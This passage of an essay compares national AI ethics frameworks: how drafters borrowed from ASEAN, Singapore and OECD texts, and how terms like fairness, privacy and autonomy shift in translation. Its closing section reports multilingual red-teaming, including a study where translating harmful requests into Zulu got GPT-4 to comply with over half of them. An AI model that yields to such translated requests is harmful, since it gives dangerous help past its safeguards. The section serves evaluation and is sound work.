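Frameworks may also look alike because their drafters read the same texts. The clearest case is the regional guide that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published in February 2024. Its governance section has four parts, on internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. Their headings match, word for word, those of Singapore's 2020 framework, which the drafters cite. Some of the advice is also nearly identical. Both texts recommend a log that helps companies present results to "different tiers of stakeholders with different interests and levels of expertise".

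ASEAN asks governments in the region to consult its guide when they make policy. Malaysia published its own guidelines seven months after the guide came out, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that they refer to it as well as to OECD and UNESCO principles. A Malaysian official who used the ASEAN guide would also have encountered ideas from Singapore's approach and the European Union's guidelines, because ASEAN's drafters had consulted both.

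The OECD's principles of May 2019 have probably had the widest influence. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* says that more than 47 countries adhere to them and that they informed Scotland's AI strategy. In June 2019 the G20, which includes India, Indonesia, South Africa and South Korea, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. Countries have also influenced the OECD. Singapore took part in its expert group, and Japan published its own principles two months before the OECD did.

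South Africa's drafters may have borrowed from a study instead of another government. Seven of the twelve pillars in the 2024 framework closely match themes in the 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues, including unusual ones such as "professional responsibility" and "human control of technology". If the drafters did borrow from the review, the next reviewers will count the framework as further evidence of agreement even though it partly derives from a summary of earlier documents.

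UNESCO's readiness assessments explain much less. For each assessment, a government answers a long questionnaire about its laws, society and culture, economy, education and infrastructure, and UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations. The method dates from 2023, so it can't account for the earlier texts of Japan, New Zealand, Singapore or India. Indonesia's report came out in October 2024, ten months after the circular, but it could have influenced the draft regulation. The questions about culture could even lead countries to write more distinctive texts.

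Indonesia is the hardest case for the copying explanation. The Future of Privacy Forum describes its circular as focused mainly on the national context, without the foreign references found in Malaysia's guidelines. Yet most of the circular's nine values are familiar from other frameworks. Its drafters may have copied without saying so, or they may have reached similar values because AI causes similar problems in most places. For example, any country whose banks use AI to assess borrowers has a reason to write about privacy and transparency.

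A drafter may copy a sentence because it says what citizens already think, so copying doesn't prove that people disagree with the result. But the copied sentence doesn't show whether anyone asked them.

### What eight countries can't show

Suppose five of the six diverse countries in the table had mentioned religion, and neither Japan nor South Korea had. That pattern could still be due to chance, since five mentions scattered at random among the eight countries would all fall in the diverse group about 11% of the time. The countries also weren't chosen at random, and they differ in many other ways. Malaysia, India, South Africa, New Zealand and Singapore were all once under British rule, and officials there can easily adapt a foreign text written in English.

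Statistical tests also assume that the cases are independent. In 1888, after the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in hundreds of societies, Francis Galton asked how many of them had got their customs from the same source. The same problem applies to AI frameworks, and adding more countries wouldn't solve it if their frameworks were also adapted from the OECD's list.

Comparing drafts would be more informative. If a ministry began with the ASEAN guide, researchers could record what it added, removed or reordered, and whether a community had asked for each change. New Zealand's charter gained its reference to the Treaty after Māori researchers complained that the draft lacked one. That is better evidence that diversity affected a text than finished documents that mention culture.

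### When a principle changes meaning in translation

Even a copied principle can change in translation. The English version of the European Union's data protection law requires organizations to process personal data "fairly". The German version uses *nach Treu und Glauben*, roughly "in good faith", and the French uses *loyale*, which suggests honest dealing. In 2020 the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri compared the law's language versions and found that the translations of "fair" suggested correctness, loyalty or equity.

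Good faith and equity can lead to different results. Suppose a bank tells customers that its AI system gives smaller loans to people from one district. A reader thinking of good faith might be satisfied because the bank has deceived nobody, but a reader thinking of equity would want to know why people from that district get less. Every language version of EU law has equal authority, so judges have to reconcile them. A voluntary national framework usually has no court to do this.

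The philosopher Lü Yao-Huai has described how the Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, used to suggest a shameful secret and later came to cover personal information more generally. Someone who still hears the older meaning might wonder why an honest person would need privacy. Japanese speakers borrowed the English word as *puraibashii*, and a Tokyo court recognized a right to privacy in 1964, in a case about a novel by Yukio Mishima. Both languages now have a workable legal term, but a ministry shouldn't assume that an older reader and a young lawyer understand it the same way.

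People may agree on how to translate "autonomy" and still disagree about who has it. In 1997 the philosopher Ruiping Fan argued that the Western principle of autonomy in medicine gives the decision to the patient, while an East Asian version gives it to the family. A hospital's AI system would therefore report a cancer diagnosis to different people under the two versions. Fan was describing broad traditions, and many patients in Seoul or Taipei want to be told before their families are.

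The most consequential example within one country is the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English text, the chiefs gave the Crown "sovereignty", but the Māori text uses *kāwanatanga*, which is closer to governance. New Zealanders still argue about the difference, so an agency can promise to respect the Treaty when it uses AI without saying how much authority over data it thinks Māori kept.

Translators could reduce these problems by publishing a short example with each principle. If readers could see in the French, German and English versions whether the bank's loans were considered fair, they would notice a disagreement much sooner. Drafters could also write the versions at the same time, with native speakers of each language present, and change any word in the original that doesn't translate well.

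### Testing safeguards in different languages

A framework can promise equal treatment in every language while the AI systems people use behave worse in some of them. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests and gave them to GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but more than half in Zulu, the most common home language in South Africa. A company that tested it only in English would have reported that the model's safeguards worked.

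IMDA's exercise looked for bias rather than dangerous advice. The 54 experts met in Singapore in November 2024 and questioned four language models in English and a regional language. They wrote as ordinary users, without trying to trick the models. Friendly questions were particularly effective at eliciting bias. For example, a model gave a biased answer when asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people. Trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers the experts had flagged, and 86% of those had each taken only one prompt to elicit.

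About 69% of the accepted answers were in regional languages and 31% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but adds that the experts' language skills partly explain the result. The percentages are shares of the failures found, not failure rates. If the experts had tried about 2.3 times as many prompts in their regional languages, the models would have failed at the same rate in both. The models are also two years old, so the figures shouldn't be used to judge current ones.

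Singapore's team tested English and Malay, the Chinese team covered Mandarin, and an online round in December added Tamil. But a tester from Beijing might not recognize a Mandarin insult used only in Singapore. Sharing results between countries saves money, and works best for languages that people use in similar ways in both countries.

Drafters could turn this into a duty that engineers can check by requiring a chatbot's safeguards to pass the same tests in every official language before a public service uses it. This would be expensive. South Africa has eleven official written languages, so 500 test questions would produce 5,500 answers for people to judge. IMDA also found human testing expensive and is looking at ways to automate it. An automated judge would be cheaper, but someone would first have to check that it can assess answers in languages such as Zulu.
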